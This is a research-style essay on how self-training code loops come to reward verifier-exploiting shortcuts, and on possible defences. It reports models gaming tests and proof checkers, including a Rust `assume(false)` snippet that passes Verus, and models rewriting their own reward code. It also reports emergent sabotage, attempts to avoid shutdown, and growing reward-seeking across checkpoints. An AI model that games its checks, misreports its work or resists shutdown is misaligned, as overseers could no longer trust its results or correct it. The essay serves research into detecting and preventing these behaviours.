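Hidden tests are the obvious defence, because a model can't store answers to inputs it has never seen. Suppose they catch 90% of the shortcuts. On the earlier problem, where honest solutions and shortcuts each appear 1% of the time, shortcuts then make up 9% of the accepted programs instead of 50%. If the honest rate is 0.1% instead, they still make up half. After an ideal round, the only shortcuts left are ones that the hidden tests miss, so the same tests offer no further protection on that problem. Hidden tests also can't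 catch a program that exits before they run. Preventing that takes a better test runner, such as one that requires a separate result from every test.

### Trivial proofs

A proof checker rejects programs that break their specification, but it can't check whether the specification is any good. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) showed how quickly a loop can exploit this weakness. The system translates programs from Dafny, an older verification language, into Rust code that Verus can check. Llama 3.1 70B writes up to 256 translations of each program and its specification. If none verifies, a tree search tries to repair failed translations. Verified translations join a pool, and the model's next prompts include a random selection from it as examples.

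This setup is close to the self-training loop because accepted programs shape what the model writes in the next round. Unlike filtered retraining and online reinforcement learning, it never changes the model's parameters.

Normally, a critique stage removes suspicious translations before they join the pool. Aggarwal and colleagues switched it off and ran the loop on 100 programs. At first, a single translation used a statement called `assume(false)`. Applied to the earlier specification for the largest number in a list, the trick looks like this:

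```rust
fn largest(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: i32)
    // same requires and ensures clauses as before
{
    assume(false);
    0
}
```

Verus takes an assumed statement as true without proof. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Verus accepts this function even though it always returns 0. Programmers use `assume` while debugging a proof, but in the loop, the model soon used it in all its programs. The number of accepted translations kept growing, while the number of correct ones levelled off.

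After the statement was banned, the model still exploited the verifier by leaving small gaps in its specifications, writing degenerate translations, or using rarer debugging features. One such feature permits infinite loops, and a function that never finishes can't return a wrong answer.

The full critique stage has three filters. The first searches the text for known tricks, including `assume(false)` and preconditions that make the task trivial. The second prompts a language model several times to compare the translation with the original program, and rejects the translation if enough of the answers report a problem. In the third, adversarial filter, a model makes 32 attempts to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts such a program, the specification is too weak and the filter rejects the translation. Successful exploits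 become examples for later attempts, so this filter can improve over the rounds.

By the end, the system had collected 247 translated programs and 579 exploits, which suggests that the model wrote many weak specifications. Each filter has a gap. A list of banned features covers only known tricks, and the comparison model may misread the original the same way the translator did. The adversarial filter misses any weakness that the model can't find in 32 attempts, and it could also reject a good specification whose honest solution is trivial.

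One bad example among thousands in the training data would probably have a smaller effect than one shown directly in a prompt, but the effect would be harder to undo. Aggarwal and colleagues could delete a bad example from the pool, whereas a team that has already trained on it has to retrain from an earlier model.

### How shortcuts spread to other problems

The split stays at 50% only when one problem is considered alone. A second problem might have the same two 1% rates, but the first round happened to accept none of its programs. Training on other problems might raise its shortcut rate to 10%, because the trick is the same everywhere, but its honest rate only to 2%, because an honest solution needs a different algorithm. In the next round, 83% of its accepted programs would be shortcuts, but the round would look like a success because the problem's pass rate would have risen from 2% to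 12%.

Early evidence for this kind of transfer came from expert iteration. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering the user to editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. Training on the earlier tasks led to more cheating on the later ones. After the whole series, the model rewrote the code that computed its own reward in well under 1% of attempts at a task it had never trained on. Retraining the model not to cheat on the early tasks reduced this tampering but didn't eliminate it. Because the training imitated high-scoring samples, the result applies fairly directly to a self-training loop, though the tasks were built to be easy to game.

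*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning alone can teach a model to cheat. Its training set has over a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a simple function that only satisfies the given tests. The fine-tuned models also cheated in new settings, and GPT-4.1 showed unrelated bad behaviour, such as trying to avoid shutdown. A loop that accepts shortcuts does the same kind of fine-tuning, but its accepted set would normally also include honest programs, so the effect could be weaker.

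Shortcuts may transfer so well simply because the model sees them so often. Suppose a loop has 1,000 unrelated problems and accepts ten programs for each, and one of the ten always uses the same general shortcut. The model then sees 1,000 examples of the shortcut but nine honest solutions to each problem. Only 10% of the accepted programs are bad, but the model practices no other technique nearly as much.

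*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of a related effect in online reinforcement learning. The toy model divides attempts into those where the language model reasons about how to get reward and those where it uses a skill specific to the task. Both approaches improve with practice and transfer to other tasks to some degree. On a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more successful or improves faster. Adding more tasks favours it further, provided it transfers well, so with enough variety it can dominate even from a very low starting rate.

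In the toy model, getting better at the task doesn't help an attempt that reasons about reward. Its author calls this assumption probably unrealistic. One reader separately objected that if a model needs the specific skill anyway, it gains little by also learning to reason about reward. This objection is weaker for a shortcut such as looking up answers, which replaces the skill completely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning setups, so applying it to filtered retraining is an inference. If it does apply, teams face a trade-off.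 Variety in the problems helped the self-play methods more than difficulty did, but it also gives a general shortcut more chances to pass the verifier.

How common a behaviour is at the start also helps to predict how far it will spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained with online reinforcement learning, describes an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the samples, and its average reward exceeds that of its group by A after rescaling, then one batch raises its log-weight by

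Δθ = κη·π·A

where κη is a single constant for the training recipe. The Beam team fitted this constant on one run and used it to predict reward gains from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The combination of starting share and reward advantage predicted how behaviours changed better than the starting share alone.

Two behaviours that pass equally often have the same A, so the more common one gains weight faster. If a shortcut starts at 2% and honest solutions at 1%, the ratio between them would grow beyond 2:1 under online training. An ideal self-training round multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2:1. In either case, a team can learn a lot before training by sampling the round-zero model on hard problems and counting the shortcuts among the programs that pass.

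### From passing tests to pleasing the grader

A model that learns to cheat on code may also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about possible shortcuts, then trained it with online reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and attempted to sabotage code, though the training rewarded neither behaviour.

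The experiment used online training, and the researchers deliberately made the shortcuts easy to find. But a self-training loop with the same faulty checks would accept the same cheating programs. *School of Reward Hacks* makes it plausible that fine-tuning on those programs could cause similar damage, at least in some models.

A subtler possibility is that training makes a model prioritize what its grader rewards over the task itself. This change is hard to detect because the model behaves normally whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for it by fine-tuning two copies of one model on artificial documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model is taking into account what the grader rewards.

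They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one coding test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
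| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to follow the grader's preferred coding style more as the run went on, though the strength of this trend varied. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little, which is evidence against later checkpoints just being more responsive to the documents in general.

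Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating-trained version. This comparison is more relevant to verifier exploitation because it links practice at cheating to a broader tendency to favour what the grader prefers.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that training on verified answers needn't produce reward-seeking.

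These experiments mainly identify a risk for the self-training loop. Even with a perfect verifier, the loop gives the same credit to a program written to help the user and an identical one written to satisfy the grader. But since the loop ignores failures and usually runs for only a few rounds, it might put much less pressure on the model than o3's training did.

Fine-tuning can be harmful too. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't extend this claim to other models, and the Beam team found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change the frequency of safety-relevant behaviours. Both findings are reasons to test a self-trained model for more than its coding ability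 before starting online training from it.

### When every accepted program is honest

Removing the shortcuts from the accepted set does not always stop a model from learning to exploit its verifier, even though the model then never trains on a shortcut. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They used filtered fine-tuning, so the result is directly relevant to the loop.

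Each coding problem came with visible tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case. GPT-4o-mini wrote its reasoning and a program for each problem. Its prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and 28% of its programs did. The researchers drew ten samples per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to remove any remaining cheats. They then searched by hand for cheats that had been missed and found two or three. This left 146 examples, all with honest programs.

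After fine-tuning on these examples with the instruction to cheat still in the training prompt, the model cheated less. When that instruction was removed from the training prompt, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. The model mentioned the tests in half of the accepted examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a special case for the wrong test but then wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and on other problems it sometimes reasoned this way and then cheated.

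Among the other models, the same 146 examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment lacks a version trained on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. It also covers only one type of coding task, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think this mechanism explains why today's leading models cheat.

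An ordinary self-training round uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and cheating fell when the two prompts matched. The danger arises when a team samples with extra instructions and then trains without them. STaR does this with its hints, and a team could easily do the same by urging the model to pass the tests at all costs when sampling programs. KAT-Coder regenerates each solution without the hint, which should be safer because the stored reasoning then comes from the ordinary prompt.

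Filtering can also fail because outputs that look fine can still carry traces of a model's habits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Gemini acquired from supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. These two traits came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not.

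In the self-training loop, the teacher is the model from the previous round. If that model has learned to cheat, training on even its honest programs might pass on some of the habit. Restarting from the original parameters wouldn't necessarily help, because that model would still produce the training data. One proposed mechanism, subliminal learning, works when teacher and student share the same starting parameters, as they do in most versions of the loop, although the Gemini traits had nothing to do with code.

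### What inspection can catch

Clear cases are much easier to filter. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of unrelated test questions. They then removed 6,000 examples in different ways and retrained. Removing examples at random lowered the rate only to 13.94%. Removing those chosen by a language-model judge, which correctly identified 97.3% of the bad examples, lowered it to zero.

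The same methods mostly failed on general habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 documents and removed the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for each habit. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing documents at random, with the main exception being refusing harmful requests. When they removed all bold formatting from the training documents, the model used bold just as often. Many of the habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone.

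Their best explanation is that the model already had these habits and fine-tuning only brought them out. Something similar could apply to code. A round-zero model that takes a shortcut 1% of the time learned it before the loop began, so deleting shortcuts from the accepted set stops the loop from rewarding them but may not remove the original tendency.

A program with stored test answers is more like the bad financial advice than a habit of tone, because the fault is visible in the example itself. Inspecting the accepted programs should therefore catch many blatant shortcuts, and the pause between rounds gives time to do it. But random spot checks easily miss a shortcut while it is still rare. If 2% of accepted programs are shortcuts, a random sample of 100 includes at least one 87% of the time. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%. Even one shortcut can matter, since the trouble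 in AlphaVerus began with a single translation. It makes more sense to look first at hard problems that the model has just solved for the first time, because shortcuts make up the largest share of accepted programs there.

### Changing the training prompt

Another defence, inoculation prompting, is meant to limit what the model learns from shortcuts that get past the verifier. Developers write in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed or even wanted, so using it counts as following instructions. This should make the model less likely to cheat when an ordinary prompt doesn't give that permission. In a self-training loop, developers only need to add a sentence to each training example.

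Azarbal describes a related method called recontextualization, which reverses the prompt change that caused trouble in the 146-example experiment. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then trains on them under a prompt that tolerates it. This is meant to make the model behave well even when its instructions allow cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found inoculation prompting effective against the wider misalignment in their experiment, but Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. Inoculation prompting also doesn't fix incorrect programs that the verifier accepts. Part of the loop's training still goes to shortcuts, and the model may still use them when a new prompt resembles the permissive one it was trained with.

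Changing the model's general beliefs about cheating seems to work less well than changing the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was fine-tuned on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then trained with online reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a program could pass by exiting early or by storing the expected answers. The documents did not protect the model against wider misalignment. In a self-training loop with the same problems, every accepted program would be a cheat, so it would be sensible to fix the tests first.

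### A check that never selects training data

A second verifier can catch shortcuts that get past the first, especially if it works differently. One useful design removes what the shortcut depends on. In experiments with online reinforcement learning, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a cheating answer as one that earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once it is gone. When the loophole is a prompt hint that gives away the answer, the researchers replace it with a wrong hint, so a model that was copying the hint fails but one that was solving the problem can still succeed.

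For accepted code, the equivalent is to rerun each program with new inputs, or in a copy of the repository where the tests can't be edited. This is easy to automate and gives a clear result. But it works only for loopholes that someone already knows how to close, so it wouldn't have caught the first use of an unfamiliar debugging feature in AlphaVerus.

How a team uses the second verifier matters as much as how good it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, an August 2026 essay, points out that any reward model or monitor added to a verifier becomes part of what training optimises. The combined check is harder to fool, but it still has flaws, and training favours whatever exploits them. The same is true of a self-training loop, even though it has no explicit reward to maximise. If programs must pass both verifiers to enter the accepted set, the next model trains on any shortcuts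 that fool both.

It therefore helps to keep one verifier out of selection and use it only for measurement. In the example with equal 1% rates, the pass rate on the training tests is 100% after one ideal round. The pass rate would be 50% on a separate verifier that detects every shortcut, and 75% on one that detects half of them. The team could take either gap as a sign that something was wrong, though ordinary bugs and mistakes in the separate verifier can also cause a gap.

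The warning lasts only while the verifier stays separate from decisions about the model. If the team uses it to choose the best of twenty checkpoints, or keeps adjusting the filter until the gap closes, the team starts selecting models that exploit this verifier too. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, but it grows with every decision based on the score. A team that runs many rounds will need to replace its held-out tests occasionally and have people read some of the programs that pass every test.
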